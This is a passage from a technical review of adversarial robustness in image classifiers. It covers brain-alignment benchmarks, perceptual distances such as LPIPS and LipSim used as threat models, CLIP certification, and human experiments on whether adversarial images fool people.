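In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested whether more human-like models are more robust. They measured the robust accuracy of 144 ImageNet models with AutoAttack at three small L∞ radii. The models, mostly convolutional networks and some adversarially trained, came from Brain-Score, a library that compares models with brain recordings and human behaviour. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each type of average score explains.

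| Type of benchmark | Radius 0.25/255 | Radius 0.5/255 | Radius 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Match with human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary and altered images | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the three averages predicts robustness well, and none of the links is significant at a radius of 1/255. Even that radius is only a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. Hoak and colleagues chose small radii to spread out the models' scores, since larger radii would push many scores towards 0%. Their results therefore mainly concern differences in weak robustness and may not apply to the networks at the top of RobustBench.

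Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. At the largest radius, the best predictor among the brain measures was how well a model matched responses to natural textures in V2, the second stage of the visual cortex. Models that classified by shape when an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another also tended to be more robust. At the smallest radius, models that resembled people on tests with distorted silhouettes tended to be more robust too. Many other behavioural benchmarks were negatively associated with robustness at the two larger radii.

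Hoak and colleagues are probably too generous in calling some of these benchmarks strong predictors. They chart the correlations on a scale that runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 explains just 16% of the variation. Testing 105 benchmarks at three radii gives 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if there were no real links. The pattern for shape and texture is more believable than any single result because it appears in several benchmarks.

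They also had to leave out seven networks whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack didn't run properly on them. They suspect that earlier work overestimated the robustness of such networks. If so, Feather and colleagues' comparison of two modified AlexNets is weaker, because it relied on the one AlexNet of this kind being as robust as the other.

### Evidence that adversarial training helps

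Comparing the same network with and without adversarial training tests the effect of the training better than comparing many different networks. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, using a task where people choose which of two pictures looks more like a third. A CLIP network agreed with people's choices 85.1% of the time before adversarial fine-tuning and 91.1% afterwards. Other CLIP networks improved too, while DINO, which already matched people's choices closely, rose only from 90.2% to 90.9%. The fine-tuning used the same L∞ radius of 4/255 as the networks in Reznik and colleagues' study.

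The gain is real, but it is in judging similarity, not in naming pictures. A network can rank pictures by similarity much as people do and still put the boundary between two classes in a different place. People also recognise the metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily than those of standard networks, and researchers have used adversarially trained networks to design small image changes that shift people's choices. Each of these results requires a network to share only some of what people respond to.

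In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust version were about equally good at predicting how neurons in monkey IT, a late stage of the visual system, respond to ordinary photographs. The researchers then used each network to make images meant to drive a neuron to a series of chosen activity levels, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The robust network's images controlled the neurons precisely, and far more precisely than the ordinary network's. A related abstract, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), reports correlations above 0.8 between intended and actual responses at some recording sites. It describes the robust networks' images as more like shapes and the others' as more like textures.

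Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found no such benefit. They used recordings from two macaques viewing 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. For each pair of categories, they found the direction in the neural activity that best separates the two, and did the same in each network's last hidden layer. A picture's position along that direction shows how strongly the activity favours one category over the other. They then correlated the positions of the same pictures between two observers, whether monkeys or networks, and adjusted for noise.

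| Observers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and 43 ordinary networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and nine adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

The drop from 0.29 to 0.27 is too small to be evidence of harm, but there is no sign of improvement. Qian and colleagues recorded 100 neurons in each of only two monkeys, which looked at the pictures without having to classify them. They also warn against assuming that the result holds for people. The pictures were ordinary enough for the monkeys' neurons to separate the categories with over 90% accuracy, so this test may miss differences that appear only with specially designed images, as the prediction test on IT neurons did.

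The correlation of 0.69 suggests that adversarial training makes networks more like each other without making them more like monkeys. Yet on Reznik and colleagues' images, two robust networks agreed only 67.2% of the time, no more often than a network agreed with a person. Part of the difference must come from the choice of images, since the team searched for ones that robust networks disagree about. Networks that respond similarly to ordinary images can still disagree about images far from anything they trained on.

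## Perceptual distances in place of pixel norms

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore every change inside a ball around each training image. A ball in a pixel norm can include changes that alter the object, and it leaves out many that don't. Several groups instead define the ball with a perceptual distance, which is designed to follow people's judgements of similarity.

### How LPIPS compares two images

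The best-known perceptual distance is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It compares the activations that two images produce in a network trained for some other task, usually classifying ImageNet photographs:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers, five in the case of AlexNet.
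2. At each position in a layer, collect the activations of all the channels (one per filter) into a list, and scale the list to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's and multiply each channel's difference by a weight.
4. Take the squared length of the result, average it over all positions in the layer, and add up the layers.

As a formula, this is

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σᵢ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗᵢ − a′ₗᵢ)‖²

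Here l runs over the layers and i over the Nₗ positions in a layer. The scaled lists for the two images are a and a′, w holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. Suppose a layer has one position and two channels, both with weight 1. Activations of (3, 4) and (4, 3) scale to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which gives a distance of 0.08. Activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) give a distance of 0, because the scaling removes any difference in overall strength.

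The weights are fitted to people's choices. Zhang and colleagues showed online participants a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected 484,000 choices. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, colour changes, compression and the output of networks that sharpen or colour pictures. To fit the weights, they trained a small extra network to predict each choice from the two distances. For the VGG network, this meant fitting only 1,472 weights.

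Participants often disagreed, so even a person can't score 100% on this test. If four out of five people prefer one version, two people picked at random will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Across all the test sets, people scored 73.9%, L2 distance 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. AlexNet's activations scored 68.9% without any fitted weights, which closes about half the gap between L2 and people. On the outputs of real image-processing programs, fitting the weights added 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the network. Retraining the whole network on the participants' choices did worse on these outputs than fitting the weights alone.

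It matters for robustness that nobody designed the distortions in the data to fool LPIPS, and that Zhang and colleagues used small patches so that people would judge low-level similarity more than content. People's choices therefore show which patch looks closer, but not whether they would still give a whole picture the same name.

### A ball of changes that people should not notice

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, start from an ideal threat model that allows every change people can't notice. If nobody can tell two images apart, nobody will label them differently, so this ideal avoids the problem of digits that change class inside the ball. Computing it would require a person at every step, so they substitute LPIPS. In their neural perceptual threat model, an altered image x̃ of a correctly labelled image x is adversarial if

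f(x̃) ≠ y and d(x, x̃) ≤ ε

where f is the classifier, y the label and d the LPIPS distance. They use LPIPS without the fitted weights, and they take the square root of the sum, so the 0.08 in the example above becomes 0.28. The link to human choices is therefore indirect in their version, since the distance comes entirely from a network that learned to classify images.

Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack self-bounded if that network is the classifier under attack, and externally bounded if it is a separate network. In self-bounded training, the ball changes shape as the classifier learns. In principle, the classifier could become so sensitive to attacks that fewer altered images stay within the bound, which would make its task easier. Laidlaw and colleagues evaluate every model with the same separate AlexNet, which keeps this from inflating the scores.

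### Searching and training in the new ball

Projected gradient descent is easy in a pixel norm because the best step and the projection both have simple formulas. In LPIPS, each depends on a whole network. Laidlaw and colleagues' first attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), approximates both. It uses a matrix J that describes how much a small change to each pixel moves the activations, and looks for the step δ that raises the loss most while keeping ‖Jδ‖ within a fixed size. The best direction is

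(JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Suppose that two pixels affect the loss equally, but the first moves the activations twice as much as the second. The attack then changes the second pixel four times as much as the first. It favours changes that mislead the classifier without registering much in LPIPS. Inverting JᵀJ exactly would take too long, so the attack approximates the answer with five rounds of a standard iterative method.

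The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It tries to maximise

L(x̃) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

where L is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows in proportion to how far the image goes outside it. The attack works as follows:

1. Add a little noise to the original image and set λ to 0.01.
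2. Follow the gradient of the expression above for a set number of steps, each covering a chosen LPIPS distance. The steps shrink from ε to a tenth of ε.
3. If the image ends up outside the ball, multiply λ by 10. Repeat the search until it has run five times.
4. If the image is still outside, move it back to the boundary.

Like Mądry and colleagues' method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a model to minimize its loss on the worst-case changes to its training images, but it uses the LPIPS ball instead of the pixel ball. It finds these changes with a faster version of LPA that searches only once, raising λ from 1 to 10 during the search. This version skips LPA's last step, so some training images lie outside the ball. Each altered image keeps its original label, as in ordinary adversarial training.

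### Whether people notice

Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with human judgments, using seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. Online participants saw a photograph and then a copy, either altered or identical, for one second each with a quarter-second gap, and said whether they were the same or different. They gave 14,000 answers about 2,800 pairs. When the images were identical, they answered "different" only 4.1% of the time.

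The share of "different" answers for an attack correlated strongly with its average LPIPS distance, at 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS did better than L2. The seven kinds of attack included warping and recolouring as well as pixel noise, so this evidence is much broader than any for a pixel norm.

The 0.94 is still a correlation between averages, though. Seven attacks at three strengths give only 21 points, and a distance can order them well even if it misjudges many individual pictures. Laidlaw and colleagues also picked AlexNet because it did best on these same answers, which probably makes 0.94 a little too high. Participants didn't name the objects either, so although the label is safe where they saw no difference, the study doesn't show whether the object had changed where they did see one.

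### Attacks left out of training

The main benefit of the new ball is robustness to attacks not used in training. The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. The spatial attack, StAdv, warps the image slightly, and the colour attack, ReColorAdv, shifts its colours. "All four" is the share of images on which none of the four attacks succeeded. The last column shows accuracy under LPA at an LPIPS bound of 0.5.

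| Training | Unaltered | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Spatial | Colour | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Against the worst of the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
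| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Training against a single pixel norm gives almost no protection against spatial attacks, while perceptual adversarial training (PAT) protects reasonably well against all four attack types. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that attacks people notice at about the same rate have similar LPIPS distances but very different Lp distances, so an Lp ball containing them all would have to be enormous.

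PAT's advantage over training on all four attacks is less clear. The self-bounded version beats that baseline by only half a point, though it takes a quarter of the training time and never trains on the attacks. The AlexNet version beats the baseline by 6.4 points but is 12.4 points less accurate on unaltered images. Both PAT networks do much worse against L∞ changes alone than the network trained against those changes.

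The results are better on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, where a fifth attack alters the image through JPEG compression. An ordinary network classified 89.1% of unaltered images correctly. Training against L2 lowered this to 75.3% and gave 12.3% accuracy against all five attacks together. PAT with AlexNet had about the same accuracy on unaltered images, 75.7%, but more than doubled the combined score to 25.5%. The self-bounded version reached 32.5%, with 72.6% on unaltered images. Laidlaw and colleagues found it impractical to train against the worst of the five attacks on this dataset, so the comparison lacks the strongest competing method from CIFAR-10.

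Although the networks had not trained on these attacks, their training had covered most of the changes the attacks make. Nearly all the images vulnerable to L2 or spatial attacks were also vulnerable to LPA, as one would expect if the LPIPS ball largely contains the other two. A change well outside the LPIPS ball would be a harder test. PAT also did not make the networks robust throughout the LPIPS ball, since LPA reduced even the best of them to 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100.

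The ball also excludes most changes that people see but consider irrelevant, so Borji's complaint that pixel balls test only invisible changes applies here too.

### Two kinds of blind spot

LPIPS is a neural network, so an attacker can exploit it just as they can the classifiers it tests. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) raises this objection to every neural perceptual distance. If such a distance is too large for a change that people hardly notice, the ball leaves out a change the test should include. If it's too small for an obvious change, the ball may contain pictures of something else.

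Most published attacks are designed to find the model's first error, but Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, tried to move the activations as far as possible while changing each pixel value in ImageNet-100 images by at most 0.05. Nearly every image ended up with an LPIPS distance above 0.5, a level at which people can see a difference. The researchers call the changes nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels, and people usually noticed Redgrave and Czajka's attacks at eight. The large LPIPS values may therefore be partly right for these images.

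Attacking the choices themselves gives more convincing evidence. Ghazanfari and colleagues altered the distorted patches in Zhang and colleagues' test and checked how often LPIPS still agreed with people's original choices. With an L2 change of 1.0, which averages about 2/255 per value in a patch of this size, agreement fell from 83.5% to 78.5% on network-made distortions. With an L∞ change of 8/255, it fell to 68.9%. Nobody asked people to judge the altered patches, so some of the larger drop could be a real change in which patch looks closer to the original.

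The second error is more serious for invariance, and the unrecognisable late-stage metamers show how it could arise. LPIPS should be less prone to it than a distance based only on a network's final output, because LPIPS includes early layers, and an image with an LPIPS distance near zero has to match the photograph there as well. This protection is weaker at a bound as loose as 0.5. The same-or-different study is somewhat reassuring because it included images from LPA and PPGD, which exploit any change that LPIPS underrates if it helps to fool the classifier, though neither attack tries to change what people see.

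### Making the distance itself robust

Ghazanfari and colleagues tried to repair LPIPS by adversarial training, producing R-LPIPS. While fitting the channel weights to people's choices, they alter one of the two distorted patches to cause as much error as possible. Without an attack, agreement with people, averaged over the six kinds of distortion in the test, barely changed, from 69.8% to 69.2%, though it dropped by 3.6 points on traditional distortions such as blur and noise. Under an L∞ attack on both patches, average agreement rose from 58.7% to 62.5%, which is only about a third of the way back to LPIPS's score without an attack.

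Ghazanfari and colleagues then used R-LPIPS to attack the PAT networks. On CIFAR-10, replacing the LPIPS ball with an R-LPIPS ball cut the AlexNet version's accuracy from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. Both balls had a bound of 0.5, but the two distances have different scales. R-LPIPS is designed to give lower values to small pixel changes, so the same bound may allow larger changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the changes as invisible based on example images. They didn't test visibility as Laidlaw and colleagues did, so the drop doesn't show that PAT fails on changes people can't see.

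DreamSim, a newer distance, compares two images by the final outputs of three large networks: DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. It joins the outputs into one list per image, f(x), and computes 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Its designers tuned it on NIGHTS, a set of computer-generated pictures for which people chose which of two variations was more like a reference. NIGHTS contains 20,019 sets of three images, according to *DiffSim* (2024). DreamSim draws on judgements of whole pictures instead of small patches, but it does not compare early layers directly. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) found that DreamSim is also easy to attack. Small changes to a picture made its DreamSim distance from the original as large as that of a picture of something else.

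LipSim provides provable robustness without adversarial training. Its network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning its output never moves further than its input in L2 distance. If every output has length 1, altering one image by δ can change its distance to another by at most ‖δ‖₂. The network first learns to imitate DreamSim's outputs on ImageNet, then trains on the human similarity judgments in NIGHTS.

The choice between two variations x₀ and x₁ also comes with a certificate. If M is the difference between their distances to the reference image, no L2 change to the reference smaller than

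R = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

can reverse the choice. For example, if the distances are 0.30 and 0.20, and the outputs for the two variations are 0.5 apart, the certified radius is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Computing R takes almost no extra work, whereas earlier certificates for perceptual distances needed many noisy copies of each image.

The proof gives only a narrow guarantee. Because the outputs have length 1, M can never exceed ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂, so R can never exceed 1. On an image with 150,528 values, an L2 change of 1 spread evenly is about two thirds of a brightness level per value. The proof also relies on the pixel norm that perceptual distances were meant to replace. A pixel-norm guarantee is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it addresses only the first kind of blind spot, since a 1-Lipschitz network can still give nearly the same output for two pictures that look quite different.

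LipSim can't use DreamSim's large networks directly because they aren't 1-Lipschitz, so it uses a network trained to imitate them. Ghazanfari and colleagues report that this network still agrees well with people's choices. Robustness and agreement with people can also improve together, as they did when Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP networks.

### How far the lemma on aligned distances applies

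Tramèr and colleagues' lemma rules out an easily built distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, but not one that is useful near a given image. LPIPS could put a black cat closer to a black dog than to a white cat without invalidating a robustness test, as long as the dog and the white cat were both well outside the ball around the black cat's image.

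It is still unknown how far a typical photograph is, in LPIPS distance, from the nearest image that people would label differently. The same-or-different study supports a ball small enough that people don't notice the changes within it. To justify a larger ball, someone would have to search it for pictures that people label differently, as Tramèr's team did with digits.

Better classifiers may not provide better perceptual distances. Among the networks that Zhang and colleagues compared, those with features more useful for classification tended to agree more with people's choices. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes later work on the same test in which more accurate classifiers sometimes agreed less with people.

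The 2025 paper on safe and unsafe corruptions drops the assumption that changes of equal size are equally dangerous. In its example, any L∞ ball large enough to include a harmless corruption of a rose hip photograph also includes a corruption that makes "rose hip" the wrong label. Its threat measure depends on the image and the direction of the change, so it can distinguish between two corruptions of the same L∞ size.

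Recent attack papers mostly use perceptual distances alongside pixel norms. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* cites DAASH, an attack that combines several Lp attacks with SSIM and LPIPS to make its changes look better within a pixel limit. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) measures its attacks with LPIPS and DISTS, a similar distance, but treats a lower value only as less measured distortion, not as evidence that people can't see the change.

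### Naming the allowed changes directly

The Wasserstein distance measures the least work needed to turn one image into another by moving brightness around, where work is the amount moved times the distance. It gives small values to small movements, so it suits shifts better than L2 does. But shifting a digit with 100 ink pixels by one pixel gives a distance of 100, while turning a 3 into a 5 by moving ten ink pixels eight places gives only 80. Like pixel norms, it can therefore rate a change that turns one digit into another as smaller than a change that leaves the digit the same. The closest human evidence is also unfavourable, since the related earth mover's distance failed to predict what Sen and colleagues' participants noticed.

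Rotations, warps and colour shifts have better support. The rotated and shifted dog and horse in Sharif and colleagues' paper are easy to recognise, and Laidlaw and colleagues measured how often people notice StAdv and ReColorAdv at three strengths. Those measurements let us compare these attacks with others at equal visibility, but not determine at what strength people would stop recognising the object. Each attack also covers only one kind of change. In the CIFAR-10 results, networks trained only against the colour attack had 0.0% accuracy against the spatial one.

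Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks are meant to avoid this narrowness by testing models on many kinds of change that were left out of their training. One of these benchmarks, by Kang and colleagues (2019), is the source of the JPEG attack in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, so there is data on how visible that attack is to people. The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge of 2018 goes further and accepts any image that people put in one class and the model puts in another. It is the most faithful of these tests and the hardest to automate because it relies on human labels by definition.

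### Certificates for changes described in words

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, let the user describe the change in a text prompt. They work with CLIP, which turns a picture and each class name into vectors of length 1 and picks the class whose vector is closest in angle to the picture's. For a photograph of gyoza (Japanese dumplings), a certificate for "triangular" works like this:

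1. Compute the vectors for "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Together they define a plane.
2. Split the photograph's vector into a part in that plane and a remainder.
3. Turn the part in the plane gradually towards the "triangular" vector, and leave the remainder alone.
4. Calculate exactly where the predicted class changes.

The last step is possible because the lead of one class over another depends on the angle φ in a simple way:

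A cos φ + B sin φ + C

A, B and C are fixed numbers for each pair of classes. For instance, if A = 0.03, B = −0.03 and C = 0, the lead falls to zero at 45 degrees. In the gyoza example, CLIP answers "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way, then switches to "samosa".

The proof guarantees how CLIP would classify the turned vector, but a real photograph of triangular gyoza may have a different vector. Yang and colleagues allow for this with an error margin δ. On the certified intervals, the classification can't change if the photograph's vector is within δ of the turned one. The user has to choose δ, and Yang and colleagues don't estimate how large it should be for real pictures.

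They checked the method against sequences of pictures in which the named quality gradually increases, comparing the share of each sequence over which the prediction stayed the same. For colour changes in pet pictures, the average error was 6.9 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for an older method that follows a straight line between two images. The new method's error fell to 4.1 points when it used a reference picture instead of a text prompt. They say their method does consistently better, but the text version did slightly worse in a few comparisons, such as style changes in a dataset of everyday objects (11.9 points against 10.5).

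The sequences are a weak substitute for human judgement. AI systems generated some of them, and CLIP ordered the real photographs, so what counts as more triangular or more colourful depends partly on the model under test. The certificate also can't show whether the switch to "samosa" at 77% is a mistake, which would require people's labels for such pictures. If people would make the same switch, a longer certified interval for "gyoza" would mean excessive invariance.

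## How stable human viewers are and how to test with them

People don't all name an image the same way, but the definitions of both kinds of adversarial example give each image a single human label, O(x). If 95 of 100 people call a picture a cat, a small change to it might lower that number to 90 without changing the label, or it might make most of them say "dog". Since 2018, experiments have produced both results. The outcome depends on the size of the change, the networks used to design it, how long people look, and which answers they can give.

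### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks on networks also affect people. Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, so they attacked ten ImageNet networks together. An attack that fools many networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. Each network first blurred the picture towards its edges, roughly as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't rely on detail people would miss.

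The pictures came from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The attack altered each cat picture to make the networks classify it as a dog, and vice versa. It could change each pixel value by up to 32 brightness levels, which is eight times the usual ImageNet radius and enough to be visible on the screen. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns that cut short further processing. They then pressed a button to choose one of the two classes.

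Any visible pattern might cause mistakes, so Elsayed and colleagues added two controls. In the first, they turned the pattern upside down before adding it to the picture. The pattern was just as strong but no longer lined up with the animal. It changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. In the second, the picture showed something else, such as an aeroplane, and people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog". They aimed a slightly stronger pattern at one of the two answers, and for all three pairs of answers, people chose that one significantly more than half the time.

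People also made more mistakes with the aligned pattern than with the upside-down one. Elsayed and colleagues show the size of this effect only in a graph, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval), so the alignment changed about one answer in 15.

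Elsayed and colleagues conclude that their images fool people in a hurry but not people with unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues retested the cat and dog images with 50 people and no time limit, and people still made more errors with the aligned pattern (13.5% compared with 8.9%). The researchers accept that the pattern may cover parts of the animal that people need to see, so some of the original effect may not come from a shared weakness.

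### Smaller changes and unlimited time

To study smaller changes, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. The copies stayed on the screen until the person chose. The changes were at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, and about 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

- The photograph showed a cat. One copy had a pattern that raised the networks' score for "cat", and the other had a pattern that lowered it.
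- The photograph showed something else. One copy had a pattern aimed at "cat", and the other had the same pattern mirrored.
- The photograph again showed something else. One copy had a pattern aimed at "cat" and the other a pattern aimed at "truck". People judged in separate rounds which copy was more like a cat and which was more like a truck.

The last design gives the clearest evidence, because a copy that only looked sharper or more distorted would not match the networks' answers to both questions. Its weakness is that the questions are strange, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

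Across all four sizes of change, people chose the copy that the networks favoured about 54% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the other two, where chance is 50%. With changes of 2 levels, people in the last experiment chose it 52% of the time. They would reach 52% if the pattern decided 4 of every 100 choices and they guessed the other 96. A network that had played no part in designing the patterns scored 85.3% on the same kind of choice, which by the same calculation means the pattern decided about 71 of every 100.

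The patterns that had the strongest effect on a network did not reliably have the strongest effect on people. Across individual images, the correlation between the two effects was between 0.13 and 0.29.

Veerabadran and colleagues designed these tasks so that both copies show the same object, which means people can't use it to choose between them. When people had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels. The experiments therefore show that people share a slight sensitivity to the patterns, but the patterns didn't make the pictures look like something else.

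### Changes that show people another animal

Adversarially trained networks can guide much stronger changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used versions of ResNet-50 to alter ImageNet photographs by an L2 distance of up to 30. Spread evenly across the image, a change of 30 alters each pixel value by about 20 brightness levels. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of up to 30 hardly affect people's answers. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no noise pattern afterwards, and chose from nine kinds of animal.

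Changes designed with an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people's answers. With a network trained against L2 changes of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. Someone guessing among the nine options would also be wrong 89% of the time, so this figure alone doesn't show that people saw a different animal. The evidence for that comes from a second experiment, which used the network to steer each picture towards a chosen category. People picked that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the chosen animal, within the same limit, had no effect.

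The first result changed little when people saw the pictures for anywhere from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so short viewing time doesn't explain it. Gaziv and colleagues conclude that human categories are far less stable than researchers assume. But people may have correctly reported what the altered pictures showed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, so a limit of 30 leaves room to draw a new object. Under either interpretation, the human label changes within this limit, so a model that kept its label under every L2 change of up to 30 would disagree with most viewers about many of these pictures.

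The result does not extend to most published tests, which allow much smaller changes to the image. By Gaziv and colleagues' measure, the steering became appreciable only at a distance of about 9, three times the radius used to train the network.

They also compared people with a second network of the same kind, trained from a different random start. This is fairer than testing the network used to design the changes, because the attack had no access to the second network's weights or to anyone's brain. The changes still had to be about twice as large for people as for the second network to produce the same error rate.

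An attacker with full access to a person's visual system might be able to fool them with a much smaller change to the image. Measured robustness is only an upper bound on true robustness, and the bound is looser for people than for models because every attack on people has to be designed using something other than their own visual system.

### Time, task and the answers offered

| Experiment | Size of change | Viewing | Question | Effect on people |
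|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | L∞, 32 levels | 63 or 71 ms, then noise | Cat or dog? | Errors up by 4 to 9 points |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | L∞, 2 levels | No limit | Which copy is more like a cat? | 52% follow the pattern (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | L2, 30 | 200 ms | Which of nine animals? | 60% choose the target (chance 11%) |

The size of the changes alone doesn't explain these differences. Changing every value in one of Gaziv and colleagues' pictures by 32 levels would produce an L2 distance of about 49, so Elsayed and colleagues may have made larger changes but found a much smaller effect. The choice of network probably mattered more, since changes made using ordinary networks had little effect on people in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment too.

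The list of possible answers can also create agreement between people and networks. When people have only a few labels to choose from, a patch of colour can be enough for an educated guess. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often tell which label a network had given to an image, even one that looked like television static. They took this as a sign that people and networks respond to some of the same features. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak, varied widely between people and images, and fell almost to chance once they controlled which images and answers they used.

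Human invariance is a matter of degree, and any measurement of it needs to be reported with the viewing conditions. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, for example, two people agreed on 81.3% of the controversial stimuli when they had two options and no time limit. Feather and colleagues' participants had 16 options and 300 milliseconds, so their scores can't serve as a human standard for that test.

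A researcher can easily give a network the same options as people by ignoring its scores for every other class. Matching the viewing time is harder, because most classifiers process an image in one fixed pass, while people can keep looking. Showing people an image briefly and then showing noise may limit them to something closer to a single pass, which suits a comparison of how people and networks process images. The correct label, however, should come from people who have plenty of time. Elsayed and colleagues follow this rule when they judge whether a hurried answer is a mistake.

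### Asking whether a picture looks altered

Some attacks have no pixel limit and rely on changes that are supposed to look natural, such as repainting a wall. Only people can confirm that these changes pass unnoticed. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found that most papers on such attacks either skip this check or do it too loosely to support a conclusion. Their protocol works as follows:

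1. Recruit people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, selecting those who report fluent English and normal colour vision.
2. Show five colour-vision test images, and exclude anyone who gets one wrong.
3. Show six pairs of pictures, each with one obviously edited picture, and exclude anyone who misses more than one.
4. Ask each remaining person to rate 106 pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty are untouched ImageNet photographs, 50 come from the attack, and six check attention. Failing two of the checks leads to exclusion.

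The analysis then has to show that altered and untouched pictures received nearly the same average rating. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it may miss a real difference when there is too little data. Fazlija and colleagues instead use an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the averages differ by more than 0.2. An attack passes only if the ratings rule out a gap that large in both directions, each at the 5% level. The analysis also accounts for different people rating different pictures.

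The sample size and the margin both come from drawing millions of smaller groups from the 196 participants in the first three experiments. Groups of 50 gave stable averages, and the margin of 0.2 reflects how much the ratings of untouched photographs varied.

The study applied the protocol to six attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models to redraw some or all of the picture. All six targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255. Of the 599 people invited, 346 gave usable ratings.

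| Attack | Type | Fooled the network | Rating, altered | Rating, untouched | GPT-4o's rating, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | −0.91 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | −1.41 |
| NCF | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.63 |

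Every attack failed the equivalence test. Failing doesn't prove that a difference exists, although Fazlija and colleagues treat it as proof. Their conclusion is still safe here, because even the smallest gap, 1.1 points for AdvPP, is more than five times the margin. The robust target may have made the attacks look worse than in their original papers, since fooling it probably takes stronger changes than fooling an ordinary network.

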